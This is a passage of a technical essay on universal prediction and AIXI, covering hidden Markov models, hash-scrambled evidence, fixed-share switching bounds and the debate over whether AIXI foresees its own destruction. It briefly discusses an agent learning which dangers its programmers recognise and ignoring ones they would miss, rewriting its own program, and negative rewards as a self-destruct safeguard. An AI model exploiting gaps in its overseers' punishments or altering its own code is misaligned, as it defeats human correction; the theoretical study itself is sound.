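AIXI's hypotheses can include the person behind the hands. A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue pointed out that a sequence predictor predicts only its input, but its hypotheses are programs that can model an entire universe. The same is true of M, whose hypotheses can contain a trainer with moods, muscles and a sealed envelope even if M receives only 0s and 1s.

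The hidden Markov model is a simple kind of hypothesis with hidden states. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (Zubia and Jansen, 2026) defines it by the number of hidden states, the probability of starting in each, the probabilities of moving between them, and the probability of each output in each state.

For example, suppose an alert trainer sends a 0 at one step in 1,000 and a tired trainer at one step in five. After each symbol, an alert trainer has a 1/100 chance of becoming tired, and a tired one has a 1/10 chance of recovering. After a long run of 1s, a predictor given these figures puts the chance of a 0 at about 0.8%, so there is little warning of the first break. If a 0 then arrives, the probability that the trainer was tired when sending it is about 88%, and the chance that the next symbol is also a 0 rises to about 16%, roughly 20 times the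 chance before the first 0.

M includes this model because its hypotheses include all computable probability distributions. It also includes detailed simulations of the trainer's body, but a run of 1s can't distinguish simulations that differ only in a starting state whose effects have not yet reached the output. Measuring the trainer's muscles could distinguish them before the break.

### Mechanisms that no output can separate

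Some mechanisms never differ in their output probabilities. Suppose Clara draws a ball at each step from a bag with one black ball in a hundred, puts it back, and sends a 0 if it was black. David instead writes a number in an envelope before he starts. He chooses it at random so that the number n has probability

(99/100)^(n−1) · 1/100.

He sends 1s until step n and then a 0. After each break, he prepares a new envelope in the same way and starts counting again.

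Clara's breaks depend on chance at the moment she sends them, while David's are fixed in advance. But every finite sequence has the same probability under both mechanisms. For example, a run of 500 1s followed by a 0 has probability (99/100)^500 · 1/100 in both cases. Bayes' rule multiplies an observer's prior odds between Clara and David by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is always 1, so the odds never change, however many symbols the observer sees.

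Zubia and Jansen call two hidden Markov models output equivalent if they give every finite sequence the same probability. No one can then tell from the output, however long, which of the two produced it. Adding hidden states that don't affect the output, or renaming the existing ones, always gives an equivalent model. Researchers therefore ask narrower questions, such as whether any other model with the same number of states has the same output probabilities.

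Zubia and Jansen prove that an algorithm with a manageable amount of memory can answer several versions of the question of whether a model is unique. They also show that some versions are at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Answering the question would not let an observer separate equivalent models, however much computing power the observer had.

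Hayashi (2018), in *Local Equivalence Problem in Hidden Markov Model*, treats such models as the same for practical purposes. This doesn't affect predictions of the next symbol from the sequence, since equivalent models give the same probabilities. But the difference between the models matters to someone deciding whether to look for other evidence, because opening David's current envelope reveals the exact step of his next break, while Clara has no envelope.

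### Causes that are present but scrambled

A trace can also be in the data but take too much computation to read. Suppose the trainer writes a number from 1 to 1,024 in the envelope, adds 256 random bits, and publishes a hash of the result before sending any symbols. A hash function turns a string into another string of fixed length, which is 512 bits for SHA-512. The hash is easy to compute, but if the function is a good one, there is no known practical way to recover the original string from it.

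There are 2^266 possible combinations of a number and 256 random bits. A predictor with unlimited computing power could hash them all and would almost certainly find only one match, which would reveal the step of the break. A predictor with limited computing power could do no better in practice with the hash than without it. Without the random bits, anyone could find the step by hashing the 1,024 numbers.

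If the trainer added 10,000 random bits instead of 256, each possible step number could be combined with a vast number of random strings to produce the published hash. Even an unlimited predictor would then learn almost nothing about the step from the hash, whereas a hash made with 256 random bits contains that information in scrambled form.

The trainer could also produce the symbols themselves with a pseudo-random generator, a program that stretches a short random string, called a seed, into a much longer one. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, explain that the output of a strong generator looks random to any reasonably fast algorithm that doesn't have the seed. Andrew Yao showed that this is equivalent to saying that no such algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography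 relies on the assumption that they do.

If the seed has 128 bits and the trainer sends a million symbols, M's total loss is at most 128 bits plus the length of a program for the generator, while a fast predictor loses about a million bits. Finzi and colleagues prove more generally that a generator's output contains only as much randomness as its seed by the usual measure, but almost as much as a string of coin tosses for an observer with limited time.

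A predictor that knew the generator and had unlimited computing power could try every seed. After 150 symbols, the chance that any wrong seed still fitted would be about one in four million, so it could predict the rest. But a computer that tested a billion billion seeds per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Conditional mutual information doesn't account for this computing time, so it can greatly overstate how much a scrambled sign helps a real observer.

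The forum post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* applies the idea to AIXI. In each round of a game, the agent sees a 512-bit string h and presses one of two buttons, 0 or 1. It then sees a 256-bit string s whose SHA-512 hash is h. Pressing 1 earns a dollar and pressing 0 earns nothing, so the strings don't affect the reward.

AIXI could find s before pressing a button by searching all 2^256 strings. AIXI-tl, a computable version, considers only programs of limited length and running time, and relies on proofs about how much reward they will earn. It can't prove that the current h is the hash of any 256-bit string, although every earlier h was. The post argues that AIXI-tl therefore has to treat the current round as special. Its prior might then favour the wrong button in every round, however many it had played.

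The post's author admits having no proof that AIXI itself would play well. One commenter replied that AIXI-tl should cope, because the link between h and s is irrelevant to the link between buttons and rewards. The author answered that failing to prove that h is a hash has the same effect as reliable evidence that it isn't one. Neither gives a full derivation, so the claim that AIXI-tl can't learn the game is unproven. The difference in predicting s is clearer, since an unlimited predictor can name all 256 bits in advance and a practical one can only guess.

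### Adapting after a break

After a break, a trainer may return to the old pattern or begin a new one. A predictor that gives too much weight to its past success can be slow to recover when the pattern changes.

Suppose a Bayesian predictor averages two simpler predictors, Ones and Zeros, starting with equal weights. At every step, Ones gives a 1 a 99% chance and Zeros gives a 0 a 99% chance. The sequence is 1,000 1s followed by 1,000 0s. Each 1 makes the weight of Zeros 99 times smaller relative to that of Ones, and each 0 makes it 99 times larger, so the weights are equal again only after the last 0. The predictor loses about 6.6 bits on almost every 0, or more than 6,600 bits in total. Someone who used Ones for the first half and Zeros for the second would lose only 29 bits over the whole sequence.

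*Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes the standard way to judge a method for this problem, which is to compare it with someone who divides the sequence into segments after seeing all of it and picks the best predictor for each segment. The method has to work without knowing the segments or the best predictors in advance.

The best-known solution is fixed share, which Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, analysed for any list of predictors. It makes two changes to the weights after each symbol:

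1. It updates them by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes a small fraction α of every predictor's weight and divides the total equally among all of them.

The second change prevents any predictor's weight from falling close to zero. With α = 1/1,000, fixed share recovers from the switch to 0s within a few steps.

| Symbol after the 1,000 1s | Chance that fixed share gives to a 0 | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
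| First 0 | 1.0% | 6.6 |
| Second 0 | 5.7% | 4.1 |
| Third 0 | 83% | 0.3 |
| Fourth 0 | 99% | 0.02 |

Fixed share predicts the first 0 no better than the ordinary average does, but its total loss on the first three 0s is about 9 bits lower. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) uses a version of fixed share to detect changes. The method is designed to keep its loss close to that of an ordinary weighted average until a change occurs, so a gap between the two losses is evidence that the source has changed.

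### The price of each break

Fixed share is equivalent to a Bayesian average over every possible schedule of predictors. A schedule starts with one of k predictors, each with probability 1/k. Before each later step, the predictor stays the same with probability 1 − α, and with probability α it is redrawn at random from all k. In *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, Koolen and de Rooij (2013) use this equivalence to give a short proof of Herbster and Warmuth's bound.

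Take any schedule with t steps and b switches. Its prior probability is at least

k^−(b+1) · α^b · (1 − α)^(t−1−b).

As with dominance, the average can't lose more than this schedule by more than minus the logarithm of its prior probability. So

extra loss ≤ (b + 1) log₂ k + b log₂(1/α) + (t − 1 − b) log₂(1/(1 − α)).

The first term is the cost of identifying the predictor for each segment. The other two are the cost of timing: the first of them pays for switching when the pattern changes, and the second pays for staying put when it doesn't. If α equals the actual share of switches, b/(t − 1), the timing cost is at most log₂((t − 1)/b) + 1.44 bits per break. The total price of a break is therefore at most

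log₂((t − 1)/b) + 1.44 bits for its timing, plus log₂ k bits for the new pattern.

For example, suppose a sequence of 10,001 symbols has 10 breaks and the list contains 16 predictors. Each break adds about 15.4 bits, 11.4 for its timing and 4 for the new pattern. The first pattern adds another 4 bits, for a total of about 158.

Little of the loss from not knowing when the breaks occur is avoidable. Specifying 10 positions out of 10,000 takes about 111 bits, and fixed share loses about 114 bits to timing. If a trainer starts with 1s and alternates between runs of 1s and runs of 0s, each choice of 10 positions for the breaks produces a different sequence. The counting argument for a single break then applies here too, so no predictor can lose less than 111 bits on average over all these choices.

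The main weakness of fixed share is that someone has to choose α in advance. If α is 1/100 but the pattern changes only once in 1,000 steps, the mismatch adds about 97 bits to the bound over 10,000 steps, and this excess grows in proportion to the length. In *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, Bousquet shows how to learn α from the data. The extra loss is the same as for learning the bias of a coin, so learning how often patterns change adds no more loss than learning the rate of isolated slips. Koolen and de Rooij describe other methods, including one for changes that come in clusters, as they might with a trainer who has tired spells.

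A predictor can also save bits when a trainer returns to old patterns. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) modifies the second step of fixed share to restore some of the weights from earlier steps, so a predictor that did well before can recover quickly. Suppose the list has about a million predictors, and the trainer switches 100 times between just two patterns. Fixed share needs about 2,020 bits to identify the pattern for every segment. The modified method needs about 39 bits to identify the two patterns and 1 bit per segment to choose between them, or about 140 in total. However, its bound counts the bits for the switch times twice, so it is most useful when the list is long and the patterns often recur.

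M doesn't need a list of patterns or a value of α, because its programs include every computable schedule. If the trainer switches from one computable pattern to another at step 1,000, one program can contain the old pattern, the number 1,000 and the new pattern. The change adds about 17 bits to M's bound for the timing, plus the length of the shortest program that produces the new pattern from the old one. Swapping every 0 and 1 adds only a few bits for the new pattern, while a patternless block of a million symbols, repeated forever, adds about a million bits.

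## Breaks that come from the predictor's own hardware and inputs

A sequence can also break because something happens to the machine that receives it. Suppose a trainer would keep sending 1s forever, but an anvil falls on the predictor. If the anvil crushes only the input cable, the predictor keeps running and may receive only 0s from then on. If it damages the processor, the 1s keep arriving but the machine no longer computes M's predictions. If it destroys the whole machine, both the sequence and the predictions end.

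Log loss can't measure that last case, because it is computed only when a symbol arrives. M's bounds on total loss hold even if an anvil crushes the predictor, but they don't show whether it should have moved out of the way. The debate about damaged hardware has centred on AIXI because an agent of that kind would lose every later reward.

### The anvil argument

Critics worry that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, in which Rob criticises the model and Xia defends it, contains an argument that AIXI would not expect the anvil to end its experience.

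1. AIXI's hypotheses model its inputs, and none of them contains AIXI itself.
2. Up to now, AIXI has received an input at every step. The simplest programs that fit this record go on producing similar inputs.
3. A program that produces the same record and then switches to something unprecedented, such as endless null input, needs extra instructions, which lower its weight.
4. AIXI therefore expects its inputs to continue much as before.

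Suppose adding the instruction "when an anvil fills the camera's view, write only 0s" to a program takes 30 bits. The longer program then has about a billionth of the original's weight. The calculation resembles the 2^−K(n) result for a run of 1s, with a description of the anvil in place of the step number.

Rob calls AIXI "Cartesian", after Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the body. He suggests that AIXI might predict that it will see better once the anvil knocks the camera's lens out of the way, or that it could lift heavier objects by telepathy without its clumsy robot body.

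The third step of the argument is doubtful when the record is rich. The shortest program for a run of 1s is a simple loop, and adding a switch makes it longer. But the shortest program for years of camera images might be a simulation of the room, including the camera. When the simulated anvil crushes the simulated camera, the picture goes dark without any extra instruction. A program that kept producing pictures would need extra bits to make an exception for this camera, so it would get less weight.

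The simulation must also specify which part of the room supplies AIXI's inputs, for example the voltage on a particular wire. If the anvil destroys that wire too, one program may write 0s, another may stop, and a third may read whatever now lies in the same place. All three fit AIXI's inputs from before the accident, so their relative weights depend on their lengths.

### The countdown and the cliff

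Xia proposes adding death to the hypotheses. The programs could use a third symbol, 2, to mean death, and only 2s could follow a 2. Rob answers that a predictor will never strongly expect a 2 if it has seen only 0s and 1s.

Xia then offers the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 and says that one of the top predictions should be 2 followed by endless 0s. Rob objects that the end of a sequence is a bigger change than a shift from 2 to 0. For a Cartesian predictor, he says, it is more like finding the word "PINEAPPLE" in a list of numbers. Xia replies that the endless 0s are enough, since some deaths could look like a more complicated countdown to null input.

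Rob accepts this for the countdown but not for a cliff. By the time AIXI reaches the edge, its record is long and complicated. Every earlier run of 0s has eventually been followed by a 1, and every earlier punishment has stopped. He compares AIXI to a person who keeps getting burned or cut in implausible ways while making toast. That person has little reason to think the universe will cease to exist on the next attempt.

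Rob concedes that AIXI can expect endless null input after a countdown. If so, its hypotheses can represent a permanent loss of input, and the dispute becomes how much weight AIXI gives those hypotheses. A falling battery gauge would warn AIXI much as the countdown does, but a cliff may give no warning.

AIXI doesn't have to be certain of death to stay away from the edge. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and AIXI earns 0.5 per cycle with 1,000 cycles left, so staying at the top is worth 500. It gives a probability p to the hypothesis that the bottom of the cliff pays 1 per cycle, which would be worth 1,000. What it expects if that hypothesis is false makes a large difference:

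| If there is no prize at the bottom, AIXI expects | Value of that outcome | AIXI jumps if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cycles without reward, then 0.5 per cycle again | 495 | about 1% |
| No reward ever again | 0 | 50% |

Rob gives several reasons why Xia's plan to punish AIXI near cliffs might fail, besides AIXI noticing the trainer's hands. A robot that rescues mountain climbers has to work near cliffs, so its trainer can't simply punish every approach. AIXI would learn which dangers its programmers recognise, and might ignore one it expected them to miss. Short punishments teach it that punishments end (the first row of the table). A punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn to deter it as much as death should.

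Xia also suggests starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. Rob replies that the fear would either spread to harmless things or be weak enough for AIXI to test and discard. Xia further proposes deleting every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after a clear sign of imminent death. Rob points out that somebody would have to list in advance every series of camera images that comes just before death.

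### Damage that AIXI survives

Defenders of AIXI reply that it doesn't need a special concept of death. They argue that receiving no observations is much like receiving a black picture and a fixed reward forever, and that AIXI's hypotheses include every computable version of that.

They give a similar answer about altered hardware. Suppose damage after step 718 reverses AIXI's controls, so that the command for the left arm moves the right arm. An environment that works one way up to step 718 and another way afterwards is still a computable environment. In the self-delimiting code used earlier, the number 718 takes about 16 bits, so the hypothesis that the controls reverse starts with roughly 1/65,000 of the weight of the hypothesis that they don't, or somewhat less because its program must also describe the swap. When AIXI sees the wrong arm move, it rules out the hypothesis that the controls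 stay the same. The same reasoning covers altered sensors. Neither AIXI nor any computable agent can learn a change that no program can compute.

This is a good answer for damage that AIXI survives. Like any predictor facing a break, AIXI learns about the swap after step 718, when it can still use the knowledge. If an anvil destroys the machine, there is no later step at which to learn. Defenders accept that AIXI might not know the danger in advance, but say this is true of any learner, including a child. Knowing one's own algorithm would not reveal what anvils do. A trainer can protect AIXI as parents protect children, and this might even be easier than parenting, because AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to be worthwhile.

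### Watching other machines break

People learn that anvils are deadly without being hit by one, and AIXI might do the same. Suppose it can read the inputs of ten similar machines, and that anvils have crushed several of them, after which their inputs turned to 0s. A program with a single rule for all eleven machines predicts that AIXI's inputs will also turn to 0s if an anvil crushes its machine. A program that makes an exception for AIXI's machine needs extra bits to identify it. If it needs 10, it has about a thousandth of the weight of the program with the single rule, so the simpler hypothesis is now the one that would keep AIXI away from anvils.

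Rob denies that AIXI could reason this way. A person who sees others die can draw conclusions about all similar beings, including themselves. But AIXI isn't computable, so none of its hypotheses contains an exact copy of AIXI. He says that even two physically identical AIXIs could never fully understand each other. Another objection is that destroying one machine doesn't interrupt the inputs of the machine watching it.

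But AIXI can learn from the other machines without recognising an exact copy of itself, as long as it has a program in which the same facts about anvils, cameras and cables govern both its own inputs and theirs. A program that treated the two sets of inputs separately might be shorter, because AIXI receives its own inputs directly and the others' through a cable. Nobody in this debate proves which program would be the shortest.

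Xia argues more generally that AIXI's hypotheses include every computable program, including one that reasons as Rob does. If that program predicts better than the rest, AIXI will come to rely on it. Rob answers that simpler programs can copy his program's past predictions, and so fit the data before the accident equally well, but disagree with it about the anvil. A predictor choosing between Anna and Ben faces the same problem, and a different kind of agent would too.

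### When the machine's own code affects the outcome

A narrower criticism concerns what an agent can do, regardless of what it has learned. In the example, a robot running AIXI-tl, the computable version of AIXI, plays repeated rounds of a trading game with a partner called Omega. The robot carries goods worth $1 and Omega carries goods worth $100. Omega will swap if the robot first commits to dropping its own goods. Omega checks this by reading the first eight memory registers of the robot's computer, which must contain a short program that clearly will do nothing on the next turn except drop the goods.

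AIXI-tl can't win the $100, however long it trains, because it chooses only what goes into the robot's output register, while Omega inspects the memory that holds AIXI-tl's own program. A very simple robot with a fixed program can win every time.

In another game, Omega can feel the robot's heat but doesn't read its code. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If the robot exploits Omega's cooperation, the robot gets 3 and Omega gets 0, but working out how to do this takes a long calculation. If Omega defects, each gets 1. Omega defects whenever the robot warms up. AIXI-tl runs through a vast number of programs before every action, so it is always warm and gets 1 point per round, while a robot that cooperated without thinking would get 2.

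AIXI-tl could predict very well in these games and still do badly. Its model could correctly predict that Omega defects when the robot is warm, but the agent would have no action that cools its processor. The criticism is therefore that AIXI-tl isn't the best agent of its size and speed once it is part of the world it acts on. Hutter's optimality result for AIXI-tl assumes that the agent affects the world only through its outputs.

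One could let AIXI-tl write to its own program memory, but after the first change it might no longer be AIXI-tl, in which case the proofs about it would no longer apply. A safer design would let it choose a temporary program for the robot and then restore AIXI-tl from a backup. That might satisfy Omega in the trading game, although the designer would have to foresee the need for it. Defenders also point out that people would do badly if a partner insisted on a particular pattern in a brain scan. AIXI-tl's failures in these games therefore count less against it, but a model of an ideal agent should arguably do better than people.

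### Missing data or the wrong kind of hypothesis

Some of these disagreements are about data that AIXI lacks, and others are about what its hypotheses or actions can express.

| Event | What would help AIXI |
|---|---|
| Damage swaps its arms | Its own later observations |
| An anvil is about to destroy it | Earlier records of similar machines, and a prior that applies them to its own |
| Omega reads its program or feels its heat | Actions that change its own program or calculations |
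| Damage changes how it will choose actions | Hypotheses about its own future choices |

The first two rows are prediction problems of the kind discussed so far. The problem in the last row comes from AIXI's equation, which takes a maximum over all of AIXI's own future actions, so AIXI plans as if it will always choose the action its current method ranks best. A hypothesis can represent damage as an environment that ignores or alters AIXI's commands after some step, but it can't represent a change in how AIXI reasons.

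Rob's deepest complaint is that AIXI has one fixed rule for linking its experience to the world. The rule is that AIXI experiences whatever the environment program writes. It can't evaluate the hypothesis that seeing a 4 is the same thing as a certain pattern of bits in its hardware. Rob would replace the rule with "bridge hypotheses", which an agent could revise based on evidence. He describes this idea only informally, so one can't yet test whether such an agent would predict the anvil better.

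### Missing probability as the chance of death

M already contains programs that stop producing output, and they account for its missing probability. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI's missing probability is its estimate of the chance that it will die.

In their definition, an agent dies at a given step if the environment returns no observation or reward. The agent's policy needs both to produce the next action, so the interaction ends there. In the earlier example with five programs, the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 after 11 add up to 11/12. If AIXI had the same probabilities for its next input, it would put its chance of dying at 1/12.

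*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that each policy's value stays the same if one assigns the missing probability to a special "death" observation that repeats forever with a reward of 0. The terms this adds to the expected reward are all 0. This supports the defenders' claim that the end of all input affects AIXI's choices in the same way as endless null input, provided that the null input comes with a reward of 0.

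Because death always counts as 0, whether an agent avoids it depends on where 0 falls on its reward scale. For example, an agent with 10 cycles left might be able to stay where it is, for 0.5 per cycle, or jump off a cliff and die. Staying is worth 5 and jumping is worth 0, so the agent stays. Subtracting the same amount from every reward ordinarily doesn't change the best choice, but here subtracting 1 makes staying worth −5 and leaves jumping at 0, so the agent jumps. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment seeks certain death if rewards are always negative, and avoids it if rewards are never negative and it has a better option.

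They tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became able to, before it could improve itself further. They also admit that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

AIXI has to estimate the danger because its environment is unknown. Suppose each cycle carries a 1/6 chance of death, as in Russian roulette. AIXI compares this hypothesis with a safe one that predicts the same observations without the risk. Each time AIXI survives, the risky hypothesis loses a sixth of its weight relative to the safe one. An agent has about a 1 in 9,100 chance of surviving 50 cycles, and if it does, the odds in favour of the safe hypothesis will have risen by a factor of about 9,100.

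A predictor that has seen fifty 1s also lowers its probability for a 0, but it can correct itself when a 0 arrives. AIXI never receives the observation that would correct its estimate of the danger. Martin and colleagues prove that, along AIXI's actual history, its estimated chance of death tends to zero even when the real risk does not. The theorem is about the long run, and hardly any agent would live that long if the risk stayed at 1/6.

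The cliff is different, because AIXI may never jump. If it always takes the safe action, its record is consistent with both a world where jumping is fatal and one where it is harmless. AIXI then comes to expect to live forever, but may still believe that it would die if it jumped. Whether that belief is strong enough to keep it from jumping depends on its prior, as in the earlier calculation.

### Missing probability as ignorance

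Cole Wyeth writes in *AIXI with general utility functions* that nobody has sufficiently justified the death interpretation. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, he and Hutter instead treat the missing probability as ignorance, because a program that stops has merely failed to make further predictions. After 11 in the five-program example, the chance of a 1 could be anything from 3/4 to 5/6, and the chance of a 0 from 1/6 to 1/4.

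The choice partly depends on how one interprets M's hypotheses, a question that *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) also discusses. If one takes each program as a candidate for the process that produces the data, then a program that stops represents a world that ends. If one instead treats M as a practical way of combining predictors, without assuming that any of them is true, then a program that stops has only stopped making predictions.

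M's probability can go missing at a step where nothing threatens the predictor. Suppose a program runs all programs of up to 1,000 bits side by side and writes a 1 whenever one of them finishes. If h of them ever finish, it writes exactly h 1s and then keeps running without writing anything more. The program needs only some fixed instructions and the number 1,000, which take about 17 bits plus a constant, so after h 1s a fraction of at least about 2^−17 of M's probability goes missing, up to a constant factor. M's probability of a 0 at the same point is only around 2^−1000, because h has no description much shorter than 1,000 bits. The example is theoretical, since no trainer could send that many 1s.

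An agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance needs a rule for making decisions. Wyeth and Hutter study a rule that values each policy at its lowest expected reward over all the ways of filling in the missing probability. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so this rule gives each policy the same value as the death interpretation does.

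The two interpretations can disagree when 0 is not a possible reward. In an example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 half the time, and otherwise the environment returns nothing. Rewards in successive cycles are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Policy | Value if the missing half means death | Value if it means ignorance, assuming the worst |
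|---|---|---|
| Always take action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always take action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The agent prefers action 1 under the death interpretation, but it prefers action 2 under the pessimistic rule, because the worst that can then follow a missing observation is the lowest possible reward, 1, in every cycle. Under the pessimistic rule, subtracting 1 from every reward also no longer gives the agent a new reason to jump off the cliff, since the worst continuation gets worse by the same amount as every other.

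Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. One might instead rescale M, as Solomonoff did, and share the missing probability among the programs that still make predictions. A rescaled AIXI would have no missing probability to treat as a chance of death, so it could foresee death only through programs that predict null input. Neither interpretation ties the missing probability to the state of the machine, so AIXI can't use either one to work out which of its actions would bring the anvil down.

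### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only the environment's responses. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine "joint AIXI", which applies M to a single sequence of alternating actions and responses. The agent's actions are then part of the data, so programs that predicted them well gain weight.

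The change can make a very simple environment hard to learn. Suppose each action is a 0 or a 1, and the environment returns that symbol as the reward. AIXI's own prior loses only a fixed number of bits on this environment, whatever the actions are, because a short program can copy each one into the reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct reward doesn't converge to 1, and its total loss grows without limit. The proof uses the earlier result about a trainer who repeats freely chosen symbols.

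Rescaling helps here too. If a program determines each reply from the history, the rescaled version's probability for the correct reply tends to 1 for every sequence of actions, as long as the replies never end. Wyeth and Hutter leave open what happens when the environment involves chance, and whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that defeat it. Its choices are not computable, so they lie outside its own hypotheses, and the proof treats them as if an opponent had picked them. The proof therefore shows only a worst-case failure, and joint AIXI might behave well in ordinary environments.

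Other designs include the agent in its own hypotheses. One uses a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. With such an oracle, AIXI can consider environments that contain agents like itself. A program can approximate one of these oracles with estimates that eventually settle, so Wyeth and Hutter think the approach is underrated. Its main limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat an improvement to its own program. In a more radical model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is only a collection of bits that the environment can overwrite. This model covers the anvil problem directly, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions makes a useful theory.

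Meulemans and colleagues also build on reflective oracles. Their agents form hypotheses about whole universes, including the agent itself, how it learns and its surroundings. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agents' predictions of their own actions and observations converge to the right probabilities. That condition is hard to meet, because the true universe contains the agent and perhaps others that are predicting it. Meulemans and colleagues construct a set of hypotheses that meets this condition and includes all computable universes.

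A prior that favours short programs gives more weight to universes that contain similar agents, because a program can describe similar agents together more briefly. Each agent's behaviour is then evidence about how the others will behave. Meulemans and colleagues apply this to games. When two copies of an agent must each choose whether to cooperate or defect, both can cooperate because each expects the other to make the same choice.

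The same link could help with the anvil problem, although their work is about cooperation, not damage. An agent that expects similar machines to behave alike has a reason to think that being crushed would affect it as it affected another machine. Rob thought AIXI could not make this inference.

Such an agent still could not foresee every accident. Suppose an anvil hangs above it from a chain that is about to snap because of a hidden crack. The agent's observations so far are the same as if the chain were sound, and records of other chains would only let it estimate how often chains snap.
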